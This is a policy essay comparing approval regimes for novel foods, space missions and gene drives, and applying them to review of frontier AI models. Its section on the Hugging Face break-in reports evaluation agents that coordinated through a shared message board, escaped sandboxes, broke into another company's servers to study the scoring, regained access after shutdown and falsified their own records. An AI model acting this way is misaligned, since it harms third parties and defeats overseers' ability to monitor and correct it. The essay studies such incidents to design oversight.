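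Splitting the job would have given applicants a second boundary to worry about. For example, a private station that makes medicines in orbit and receives a crew twice a year is a factory for most of the year and a human spaceflight for the rest. Neither plan passed, and no choice of department could have settled how far new rules should go beyond what the treaty strictly requires. The Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Primary Objectives* noted that there was "no broad consensus" on that question.

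In December 2023, without waiting for Congress, the White House published its *United States Novel Space Activities Authorization and Supervision Framework*, which defined novel activities as those "not directly regulated" under the current system. It is unclear whether the refuelling craft would qualify, because the FCC regulates its radio directly and the FAA has reviewed its payload.

### The opt-in certificate

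President Trump's order of August 2025, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register, 2025), used looser wording. It called for a process for activities that fall under Article VI but are "not clearly or straightforwardly governed by existing regulatory frameworks". This wording covers the refuelling craft, but it also makes eligibility depend on how clear the law is. If two competent lawyers disagree about whether a licence covers a mission, that is good evidence that the mission qualifies.

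The order excludes human spaceflight, but the proposal that followed, the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026), lists inhabitable commercial stations among the activities the office hopes to cover. Communications and remote-sensing satellites are not eligible because their status is clear. Likely candidates include satellite servicing, data centres in orbit, mining, and work on or around the Moon. When the scheme opens, the office will publish the types of activity that qualify. This turns a catch-all into a list before anyone has to rely on the catch-all, and the office can lengthen the list as new kinds of mission appear.

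Making the certificate voluntary removes the worst problem with a vague trigger, because a company that misjudges its own status breaks no law, but it also lets companies choose not to apply. During the pilot, the certificate has "no direct legal effect" (Office of Space Commerce, *Call For Interest*, 2026). The office hopes that the FAA and the FCC will later accept it instead of parts of their own reviews. Its director, Taylor Jordan, told Congress in July that foreign policy, debris and complex manoeuvres are now "shoe-horned" into procedures built for other purposes, and that companies facing heavy regulation might register their missions abroad.

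Dunstan likes much of the design but thinks that only Congress can authorise it. The department relies on a law requiring it to foster the growth of the space industry. That is probably enough for a voluntary service, but it would be a weak basis for a compulsory catch-all, because the Supreme Court has warned agencies against finding large powers in vague provisions. In 2019 the department proposed to license remote sensing from orbit around any celestial body, but it dropped the idea after objections that the statute covered only the Earth.

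Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warned that a certificate meant to reduce uncertainty might increase it. That could easily happen if the FAA and the FCC decline to rely on the certificate, since companies would then have one more form to fill in. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), Representative Brian Babin, who sponsored the 2023 House bill and now chairs the science committee, would not say in July whether the certificate was enough or Congress still needed to legislate.

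### A mirror and four very small satellites

Two other cases show what can go wrong even when an activity triggers review under existing rules. In July 2026, Reflect Orbital got permission to launch its first space mirror, a satellite designed to direct sunlight onto the ground after dark. Tens of thousands more could follow within ten years (Wall, 2026, *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror*).

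The mirror needs an FCC licence because it has a radio, and the FCC's satellite rules deal with radio frequencies and debris. Astronomers and ecologists object to the mirror's light, which they fear will spoil observations and disturb wildlife, but nobody needs an American licence to shine light from orbit. The company therefore had to apply for a reason unrelated to what makes the mirror new. Officials who review a case because of its radio have clear legal authority to ask about the radio, but much less to ask about the night sky.

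A catch-all would not automatically fix this. The proposed certificate would probably cover the mirror, but the listed grounds for refusal concern security, foreign relations, safety and the applicant's reliability, and an astronomer's objection does not fit easily under any of them. Drafters who widen the trigger for review also have to widen what reviewers may consider.

The other case concerns Swarm Technologies, a California start-up that wanted to fly four communications satellites measuring 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimetres. The FCC refused in December 2017 because it doubted that tracking stations could reliably follow objects so small, and other operators need to know where a satellite is to avoid it. Swarm launched the satellites anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The company paid $900,000 to settle the matter, and in 2019 the FCC licensed it to operate 150 satellites.

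Swarm knew it needed permission, so a clearer definition would not have helped. The rule failed because the FCC controls transmission and has no official in place to stop a satellite from being loaded onto a rocket. The FAA checks payloads before launch, but not those on foreign rockets launched abroad. The science office's 2016 draft would have extended the prohibition to Americans wherever they launched, but it would not have given anyone the means to stop a launch in India. An AI developer depends even less on others at the last step, because it can publish a trained model's weights itself, while a satellite operator needs a launch company.

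### A date, a technique or a remainder

Each of the three older fields uses a different kind of trigger. EU food law relies mainly on a cutoff date, 15 May 1997, and adds a list of categories. A dispute about edible insects shows how the date and the list work together.

In January 2016 the Paris authorities ordered a French company, Entoma, to stop selling whole mealworms, locusts and crickets without approval. The EU's first novel food law, adopted in 1997, was still in force. Take the crickets:

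1. The date: Europeans had not eaten crickets to a significant degree before May 1997, so the crickets pass the first half of the test for being novel.
2. The category under the old law: the nearest fit was food ingredients "isolated from animals". Protein extracted from a cricket is isolated from an animal, but a whole cricket is the animal. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this reading, so Entoma had not needed approval.
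3. The category under the current law: legislators had meanwhile changed the wording to cover food "consisting of, isolated from or produced from animals". Since January 2018 the same cricket has needed approval.

People with shellfish allergies may also react to insects, and that danger was the same throughout. A date alone would have brought the crickets under review from the start. The gap arose because legislators had added a list of categories to the date.

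A fixed date prevents officials from later declaring a food novel because they dislike it. But the law doesn't say how much consumption counts as "a significant degree", and a company that wants to prove old consumption has to find sales records or recipes from almost thirty years ago, which get scarcer every year. The date is also unrelated to danger, so a mild new algal oil needs review while a traditional food that would struggle to pass a modern safety assessment does not.

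For gene drives, the obvious trigger is the technique. Scientists know when they are building a drive, so they can tell at once whether a rule applies to them. But a different technique can have the same effect. Health programmes fight dengue by releasing mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that spreads through mosquito populations because infected males cannot produce young with uninfected females. Nobody has altered a gene, so a law about genetic modification does not apply, although recalling the bacterium would be about as hard as recalling a drive. Australian regulators reviewed the first releases under their rules for veterinary chemicals, an improvisation much like the Moon Express payload review. A trigger based on genetic modification can also be too broad, because it treats Target Malaria's male-bias mosquito, whose inserted gene dies out, the same as a drive that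 spreads.

The space proposals use a residual category, which contains every activity that existing rules don't clearly cover. Only a residual category can cover a kind of mission that nobody has imagined. It shrinks over time because each new licensing law removes some activities from it, as the remote-sensing law did in 1992. The class of novel foods, by contrast, can only grow, because anything invented after the 1997 cutoff date always counts as novel.

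### The same triggers applied to AI

A cutoff date is a poor way to decide which AI models need review. If a law required approval for any model more capable than those on the market on 1 January 2026, it would at first cover a few of the best models. Within a few years it would cover almost every new model, including cheap ones that run on a phone, because AI developers replace most of what people use, whereas food inventors add a few products a year to a diet that hardly changes.

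For frontier AI, legislators have mostly chosen to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. California's S.B. 53 and a bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, use 10^26. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that computing power is an attractive measure because developers can measure it, they know the figure before training begins, and it is associated with expensive hardware that is hard to hide. Under the EU and Californian laws, developers of models above the threshold have duties such as testing, reporting or publishing a safety plan, but they do not need permission.

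S.B. 53 adds a second threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, above which a developer of frontier models has heavier duties. This spares start-ups the paperwork. But it would be a strange choice for a system of approval because, by Shavell's reasoning, it exempts the developers for whom prior review would matter most, those with few assets. A company's revenue is also little guide to what its model is like.

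A capability benchmark, such as the classified hacking test under the June 2026 order, measures something much closer to the danger. But the developer learns the result only after paying for training, and the benchmark covers only the abilities its designers chose to test.

The fourth possibility is "novel deployment", a residual category modelled on the space proposals, which cover any activity that existing licences do not. No law uses this category for AI, and it is hard to define. Because no licences exist for frontier models, the same rule would cover every deployment. A workable definition would have to compare each deployment with those the authority had already reviewed. It could treat a deployment as novel if no reviewed deployment resembles it in the model's abilities, the tools it can use, who has access and whether the weights are public.

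An invented example shows the differences. A start-up with revenue of $60 million trains a model with 200 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The start-up releases the model as an ordinary chatbot, and it is mediocre at hacking. Six months later, the company trains it further on hacking exercises in which software rewards each successful break-in. This takes another 2 × 10^24 operations, about 11 percent of the original number, and the model becomes very good at hacking. The company then sells it as an agent that probes hospital networks for weaknesses without supervision.

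| Trigger | Original chatbot | After the extra training | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Caught | Already caught, so the change sets off nothing new | Before training |
| 10^26 operations | Missed | Missed, at a total of 2 × 10^25 | Before training |
| $500 million revenue | Missed | Missed | From its accounts |
| Hacking benchmark | Missed | Caught, if someone tests it again | After training |
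| Novel deployment | Probably missed | Probably caught | When officials decide |

The dangerous step in this story is the extra training, which takes relatively little computing power. The model crosses the lower computing threshold at the wrong moment and never reaches the higher one. If a different company had done the extra training, it probably wouldn't have taken on the original developer's duties, because under the European Commission's guidelines a company normally does so only if its modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. De Mooy sensibly concludes that computing power can serve as a screen but cannot define the risk.

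The compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, roughly the pace that researchers at Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and three months later a developer could achieve it below the EU threshold. Legislators can lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more models that have become harmless by comparison.

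All the triggers in the table are also limited because they look at only one model or product. De Mooy points out that risk increasingly comes from agents that call on one another, share data and pass on permissions. Two deployments could each resemble something the authority had already approved and still do something new when a customer connects them.

### Whether a catch-all can give fair warning

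The argument for a catch-all is that past lists have turned out to be incomplete. In 1997 legislators wrote a category for animal ingredients but overlooked whole animals. Congress passed three space laws without anticipating a refuelling robot. The June order's only benchmark is for hacking, but the next worrying ability may be one nobody is testing for now.

But a person should be able to find out whether an act is forbidden before doing it. A rule that attached a penalty to "novel deployment" would fail that test badly. A cautious developer would ask permission for everything, while a bold one would decide that its product was ordinary and launch it, so the rule would most burden the cautious companies, which need it least. An official who wanted to delay a disfavoured company could also exploit the vagueness, since almost any new model is novel in some respect.

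Dunstan's alternative for space, which he calls mission registration, avoids the question of novelty by covering every mission. Anyone planning a mission would register it, disclose the plan and certify compliance, and officials would have to object if they found a problem. There are few enough frontier AI developers for this to be feasible in AI if the filing is short, but the scheme would still need a rule for which developers and releases count as frontier.

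The more promising reply is to combine a public screen with a binding ruling in advance. The screen would be a published number or description that a developer can check alone, such as 10^25 operations, or any release of weights above a certain size. Developers below it would need no permission, while those above it would describe the planned deployment and ask whether it needs full review. The government would be bound by its answer. As a precedent, De Mooy notes that export rules have long published the encryption key lengths that bring a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

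European food law already contains something similar to the second half. A company that cannot tell whether its product is novel must ask the authorities in the country where it first wants to sell it. The authorities normally have four months to answer, and the answer is published so that other companies can learn from it. If countries disagree, the European Commission can decide the food's status for the whole EU. The June order also lets AI developers ask, but the answers are not published for other developers to learn from.

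Such a ruling would depend on the developer's description, which would have to specify the model, the tools and the intended users. It would not protect anyone who later did something different. It would also have to come quickly, since many AI models remain their developer's top model for less than four months.

Unforeseen activities that fall below the screen are harder to catch. If the threshold had been 10^26, for example, the start-up's hospital agent would have needed no permission. The authority could keep a reserve power to call in a particular deployment for review, starting from the day it gives notice and with no penalty for anything before that. The government, rather than the companies, would then be responsible for spotting the unforeseen, as it should be if it cannot describe in advance what it is looking for. The reserve power would work for a model on the developer's own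 servers, because the developer can still restrict access. It would come too late for open weights, so a law of this kind would need a lower screen for them, or at least a duty to give notice before publication.

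## What exactly is approved, and what happens when it changes

Once an activity has triggered review, someone has to write down the scope of the approval. Without a defined scope, the approval would either lapse with every small change or cover whatever the applicant did next. The scope also determines what the evidence has to be about, because tests of one version of a product support another version only as far as the two are alike.

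### A recipe, a mission and a strain of mosquito

EU food law defines approvals the most narrowly of the three older fields. The official list of approved novel foods gives each one a specification, which covers what it consists of, and conditions of use, which set the products it may go into and the maximum amounts. Changing either takes a new decision. In 2009 the EU approved chia seeds in bread, up to 5 percent. In 2013 it allowed up to 10 percent in baked goods and added other uses, such as breakfast cereals, which meant people would be eating more of the same seed. A change to the food itself also requires a new decision. The EU approved house crickets in frozen, dried and powdered form in 2022, but a Vietnamese company needed a separate approval for cricket powder with some of the fat removed, which it received in January 2023.

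A boundary this precise is practical for novel foods because producers rarely change a recipe and an inspector can buy a packet in a shop and test it against the specification.

The proposed US space certificate would cover a mission. The Office of Space Commerce would let a company include several spacecraft in one application, even if they launch at different times, as long as the company can foresee their activities when it applies. For example, a fuel depot and two tankers launched a year apart could share a certificate, but it probably could not cover a third tanker for a job the company hadn't foreseen.

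After certification, the operator must give timely notice of any material change, for example to the mission's design, the company's ownership or a system that matters for safety. The Commerce Department then decides whether to amend the certificate or require a new one. If a foreign investor buys the refuelling company, the spacecraft stay the same but the government's assumption about who controls them no longer holds. Officials could review only the change in control and amend the certificate. If the company decided to refuel satellites that were not designed for refuelling, it would probably need a new certificate. Supervision is otherwise light, perhaps little more than periodic statements that the operator is keeping its commitments. An operator that fails to correct a breach can lose the certificate, and then has 21 days to ask the Commerce Secretary to reconsider.

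Under the proposal, the operator first judges which changes are material. The proposal sets a deadline for deciding on the original application but none for choosing between amendment and re-certification, and it has no rule on whether the mission may continue in the meantime. Officials can settle such questions by telephone when there are only a handful of missions a year, but they could not do so for a product that changes every week.

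A permit for a modified mosquito covers one strain at named sites. In July 2025 two national agencies in Burkina Faso authorised Target Malaria to release male-bias mosquitoes, and the villages at the field sites agreed. The team made one small release on 11 August, and later that month the government halted the project. Halting it was effective because these mosquitoes carry no gene drive.

### Why a gene drive outgrows its permit

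The National Academies adapted their 2016 testing pathway for gene drives from the World Health Organization's pathway for modified mosquitoes. Before any experiment, researchers agree with regulators and others on what would count as success. In the academies' hypothetical example, more than 95 percent of the target species takes up the drive, interbreeding with related species stays below 1 percent over ten generations, and the target population falls by more than 60 percent.

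Laboratory work comes next, in cages or other physical containment. If the results meet the agreed thresholds, the researchers move to field studies in a place that limits escape, such as a large outdoor enclosure or an island. A series of open releases follows, and then long-term monitoring. If the results are poor, the researchers go back a stage. At each stage, the approving authority learns from work at a scale where a mistake should still be small.

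That reasoning fails if a small release does not stay small. The drives that malaria researchers favour are "low-threshold", meaning that a few insects are enough to start a spread that continues indefinitely. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes developers of such drives, accepts that a clear line between a small field trial and the later phases is impractical, and suggests a spectrum of expanding releases instead. The working group report *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes* reached much the same view. The most consequential decision is therefore whether to allow the first open release, and the authority has to make it with evidence from cages and computer models. Later approvals mostly affect how fast the drive spreads and from how many places.

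Consent has the same difficulty. A village can agree to a release of altered mosquitoes on its own land, but nobody has asked the people 300 kilometres away, perhaps in another country, who will later live with them.

Nobody has a proven way to recall a gene drive after release. As of 2016, scientists had tested reversal drives, which rewrite the altered gene, only in the laboratory. Even a successful one would leave the DNA-cutting machinery in the genome. If Burkina Faso's government had halted a project after it had released a working drive, the mosquitoes carrying the drive would have gone on breeding.

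Researchers at Imperial College London are building two compatible mosquito strains, one with an antimalarial change and one with the gene drive, according to the college's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*. They plan to test the first strain alone, so that the change dies out naturally if something goes wrong, and to add the drive only if the results are good. The first field trials could start in 2027. Testing in this order postpones the irreversible step until more is known about the antimalarial change, but it can't show how the drive itself will behave. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild, and researchers quoted by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision hope to hold field trials by 2030.

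### The break-in at Hugging Face

The June executive order on AI makes the model the unit of review. The text published in the Federal Register has no provision for changes made after the government has had access to the model. Five weeks after President Trump signed the order, AI agents caused serious harm at a stage it does not cover.

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In the test, an AI agent receives software with a known flaw and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could install software through an internal service named Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

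Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. On 8 July a stuck agent asked for help by writing a request into a folder name in Artifactory, and other agents found it and replied.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed the scoring program would also check whether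 they had used the intended flaw. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

By 13 July, OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its agents until four days later.

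The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their counts are approximate, but OpenAI's own report supports their account of the main events.

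An approval requirement that applied only at public release would have missed most of this. The model that did the most damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody would have submitted it for approval. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. News that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a wider launch came on 8 July, the same day the agents set up their message board. Reviewers who examined the product as customers would use it might have been right to approve it without learning anything about this danger.

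Requiring approval earlier, at a model's first use inside the company, would help only partly, because the agents escaped during the kind of test that a reviewer would demand. An authority that wants to know what a model can do without safeguards also needs rules for containing the test. Gene-drive researchers already discuss containment with a biosafety committee before they build the organism, and the academies recommend laboratory traps for insects that escape.

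The developer also needs someone with the authority and the information to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signals. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI later calculated that its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

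Some proposed laws would leave the same gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report certain grave events, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. It is unclear whether developers would have to report an attack that begins in a test and ends on another company's servers.

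### Six things that can change

The incident also helps to show which parts of an AI deployment an approval would have to fix.

A developer who retrains a model replaces what the authority examined, even if the product keeps its name. Customers see only the model's answers and may not notice the change for weeks. The authority could record a digital fingerprint of the file containing the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered the file. The authority would still need access to the servers running the model to check that the developer is using the same file.

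Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, can greatly change a model's behaviour while leaving most of its knowledge in place. One of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, the company's next commercial model. But OpenAI stressed that the two were distinct because they had been through different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". If so, approving a model before post-training gives little assurance about the finished model. A developer can monitor customers who fine-tune a model on its servers, but if the weights are open, someone could fine-tune the model without anyone else knowing.

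Safeguards may matter as much as the weights. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own figure and may be a best case, but an authority could reasonably approve a model with those protections and refuse it without them. A developer's engineers can loosen a filter in an afternoon, and outsiders may find out only when someone exploits the change.

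Adding a tool that looks harmless can be dangerous. Artifactory was provided so that agents could install software, but it also gave them a place to leave messages and a way onto the internet. In ordinary use, the customer connects many of the tools, so the developer may not know what the model can reach, and the customer may not know what the model could do there.

Running more agents can invalidate an approval even if each agent stays the same. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way out of its sandbox. A reviewer who tests 100 agents has about a 1 percent chance of seeing an escape, since 1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01, while a customer who runs 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. If the agents can communicate, one escape can be enough to let all of them out. The developer can count the agents on its servers, but it would have to look for contact between agents that are supposed to work separately.

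Finally, the customers can change even when the software doesn't. If a developer expands access from twenty vetted companies to the general public, many more people will look for jailbreaks, some of them with bad intentions. The developer sees each new account, but not always the people who get access through a reseller.

European rules come closest to treating such changes as reasons to check a model again. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, based for example on who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or what it can reach and do. Bad results can lead to a full reassessment, which may reuse earlier findings that still hold. This resembles the choice between amendment and re-certification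 in the space proposal, except that the developer decides.

An approval covering all six would resemble a food's specification and conditions of use. It might allow a given set of weights, with named safeguards and a list of tools, to run as at most 1,000 separate agents for identified business customers. But several companies may share control of these things, so De Mooy would make whoever assembles and deploys a system of agents accountable for it, as well as the company that trained the model.

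### Taking a model back

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours of the government's letter in June. Nobody could do nearly as much about a released gene drive, but recalling a hosted model is not always so quick or complete. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and reported the research model's whole family shut down by 23 July. The model was unreleased and ran on OpenAI's own computers, yet the company says it found another version still running six days later.

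Switching off a model also does not undo what its agents have done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.

A complete shutdown also harms customers. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on these models, and that the June order to Anthropic cut them off without warning. If an approval lists safeguards, tools and customers separately, the authority can restrict just the part that went wrong. For instance, it could stop agents from running code on the internet but leave the chatbot available.

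Most of these options disappear with open weights. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could make the developer and the large download sites remove a file, but it would not reach the copies on private machines. One advantage of approving open weights is that the published file is fixed and anyone can check its fingerprint. But the developer no longer controls the fine-tuning, safeguards, tools, number of agents or the users, so conditions about them would be unenforceable.

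The authority would therefore have to judge open weights by the most dangerous use that a capable person could plausibly make of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as already requiring tests to match the abilities of potential misusers as well as the expected use, for instance by giving the model tools or fine-tuning it. For open weights, testers would have to remove the safeguards and train the model further on the dangerous task before the authority decides.

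A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, much as the Imperial researchers plan to test their antimalarial change before adding the drive. Problems in ordinary use would then appear while the developer could still switch the model off. The developer would learn little about what people do once they can remove the safeguards, so the hosted period could not replace the harsher tests.

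### Approving changes in advance

If every change to a hosted model needed a new decision, developers would stop improving their safeguards or overwhelm the authority with applications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software that uses machine learning. Its answer was the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. With such a plan, the manufacturer asks for approval of the product and specified future changes together.

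The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner, and promise to release the update only if the program still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application, but the plan does not cover an update that fails. A change that gave the program a new purpose, such as finding tumours, would need its own review.

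A comparable plan for a hosted AI agent that writes software might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Change | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The new version blocks at least as many test attacks | The developer removes a protection |
| Fine-tuning | The hacking score stays within 3 points of the approved version | The score rises further |
| Tools | The tool is on an approved list | The tool opens a new route to the internet |
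| Number of agents | Up to 1,000, kept separate | More agents, or agents that share messages |
| Customers | More businesses of the approved kind | The general public |
| Weights | None | A newly trained model, or publication of the weights |

Each update has to be compared with the approved version, not the previous one. If each update were allowed to raise the hacking score by 3 percentage points over the last, a model approved at 40 percent could reach 55 percent after five updates. The developer would also have to test changes together, because a new tool and a slightly weaker filter might be dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone.

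A stroke detector has one purpose, and doctors can check its answers against confirmed diagnoses. But a general-purpose model has countless uses, and nobody has a complete list of the abilities an update might add. A plan can therefore protect against known dangers getting worse, but it offers only weak protection against new ones. The authority would have to run broader tests of its own from time to time, including on updates that had passed.

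Models may also interfere with the tests. The agents in the July incident studied how to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found that they had succeeded in places in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. A falsified record could show a different command from the one the agent had run. The falsifications were small, but such behaviour would matter much more under a plan that automatically permits an update after a good test result. The developer should keep the test records where the model cannot change them, and a serious incident should suspend the plan until the authority has reviewed it.

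With those precautions, advance approval of changes could work for routine updates to hosted models, but not for weights that a developer has already published, because the people who then change them never agreed to the plan.

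## What the reviewer must know: evidence and expertise

In all of these fields the applicant supplies most of the evidence, because it has the product and can pay for the tests. A reviewer who cannot repeat every test must judge whether the results are sound largely by who chose the tests, who ran them and whether an outsider could run them again.

### The novel food dossier

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has the most settled procedure. Under its published guidance, an application covers what the food is, how the company makes it, what it contains, whether anyone has eaten it before and how much people are likely to eat. The company analyses at least five separately produced batches, since one good batch is weak evidence about normal production. The company also reports how the body absorbs and breaks down the food, its nutritional value, and whether it could poison people or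 cause allergies.

Toxicity testing is done in steps. Laboratories first look for damage to DNA in bacteria and cultured cells, then usually feed the product to rats for 90 days. A worrying result leads to longer or more specialised studies. A company can skip a step if it can justify doing so.

Suppose rats show no harm from a novel food at 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the heaviest consumers would eat 8 milligrams per kilogram, which gives a margin of 250. The food would pass, because after a 90-day study EFSA's scientists usually look for a margin of about 200. That figure multiplies a factor of 10 for differences between rats and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 because three months is shorter than a lifetime. EFSA estimates consumption itself, from the proposed uses and national diet surveys, so a company cannot improve its margin by forecasting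 small portions.

The company chooses and pays the laboratory, and EFSA rarely repeats an experiment. Several rules make up for this. Laboratories doing toxicity studies follow good laboratory practice, an international standard that lets inspectors trace a result back to the original records. Since March 2021 companies and laboratories have also had to notify EFSA of a study before it starts, which makes it harder to repeat a study and submit only the best result. EFSA publishes the dossier without the trade secrets and invites anyone to send in further data. In exceptional disputes, the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission a new study with public money.

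A panel of outside scientists makes the assessment. EFSA's staff and a smaller working group review the dossier and draft an opinion, which the full panel debates and adopts. The reviewers ask for more data on most applications, often more than once. Usually the company can provide it by explaining a method or running another analysis, but sometimes nobody has done the necessary experiments, and better reviewers would not help. In June 2022, for example, EFSA suspended work on 19 applications for cannabidiol, a substance from the cannabis plant, because there was too little evidence on how it affects the liver, the gut, hormones and the nervous system.

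### Guidance for gene drives before the first application

Even less evidence was available on gene drives when the European Commission asked whether EFSA's guidelines for genetically modified animals, written in 2012 and 2013, would work for insects with gene drives. At the time, nobody anywhere had applied to release such an insect, so EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms had no case to learn from. In *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* (Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues, 2020), the panel went through the guidelines section by section and asked what each would require of a gene-drive mosquito.

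The panel concluded that the existing requirements were adequate but insufficient for a gene drive. Applicants should still provide everything the guidelines asked for, except under the rules on general surveillance, which means watching for effects that nobody predicted. But the guidelines did not explain well enough what to compare the altered insect with. Candidates include an unaltered mosquito and a mosquito population that a health service already sprays with insecticide. The panel also wanted more guidance on long-term effects, the places the insects might spread to, and how disease organisms and the target species might respond.

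EFSA's method for modified organisms, like the National Academies' pathway, relies on testing in stages. Naegeli and colleagues acknowledged that cage data may not apply to the field and that mathematical models would have to supply some of the missing evidence. They suggested first releasing a related strain that dies out, much as Imperial College London now plans to do.

Governments have already released sterilised insects, *Wolbachia* mosquitoes and natural predators over large areas, and some of these, like gene drives, were impossible to recall. The panel considered gene drives new only in their biased inheritance, the intended scale of their spread, and the aim of altering a wild population instead of shrinking it. A reviewer can therefore learn much of what is relevant before the first application arrives. But knowledge of insects does not settle how large a fall in a species is acceptable,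 and the panel asked for more discussion between scientists, officials and the public on what the assessment should protect.

The few people who understand a young technology in detail are often its developers. The outside experts EFSA thanked in its consultation draft included Andrea Crisanti, whose group at Imperial had built some of the best-known mosquito gene drives. EFSA also held a workshop in 2019 and a nine-week public consultation on the draft.

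The panel had no mandate to write the missing guidance. In 2024 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms, welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives, which supplies some of what was missing. No one has yet used it to assess a real application for an open release.

### Borrowing expertise for space missions

The US Office of Space Commerce circulates each application for a certificate to the agencies that know about the subject, rather than building a panel of its own. For the refuelling craft, it might ask the Defense Department about close approaches to military satellites, the State Department about treaty duties and NASA about docking. Government engineers have relevant experience because Orbital Express, a 2007 mission run by the Pentagon's research agency, transferred fuel between two satellites.

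This is a sensible way to handle a few unusual applications a year. But each agency answers only the question it was asked, so a risk that no agency was asked about may be missed unless the small office in the middle spots it. The method also works only if somebody in government has the relevant knowledge.

To review frontier AI, the government can draw on hacking experts at the NSA and nuclear weapons experts at the Energy Department's laboratories. But no federal agency trains frontier models, so officials have no similar source of advice on how a model came to behave as it does or which of its test results to distrust. Apart from a small number of outside specialists, the people with this knowledge work for the developers.

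### The American and British testing centres

CAISI is supposed to provide this knowledge inside the government. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and other staff have also left. The administration has not found a permanent leader, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is also CAISI's acting director. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

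CAISI's output looks respectable for its budget. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments, or roughly two a month since it signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. At $10 million a year, that leaves less than $450,000 per assessment, even if CAISI spent nothing on other work such as standards. The count doesn't show how thorough the assessments were, and could include both a month of work on an unreleased model and a few days of running standard benchmarks.

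Outsiders can no longer check CAISI's tests of leading AI models. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing on the models' capabilities. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Some details should stay secret, as with the NSA's benchmark, but if CAISI publishes nothing, university researchers cannot point out a mistake in a test.

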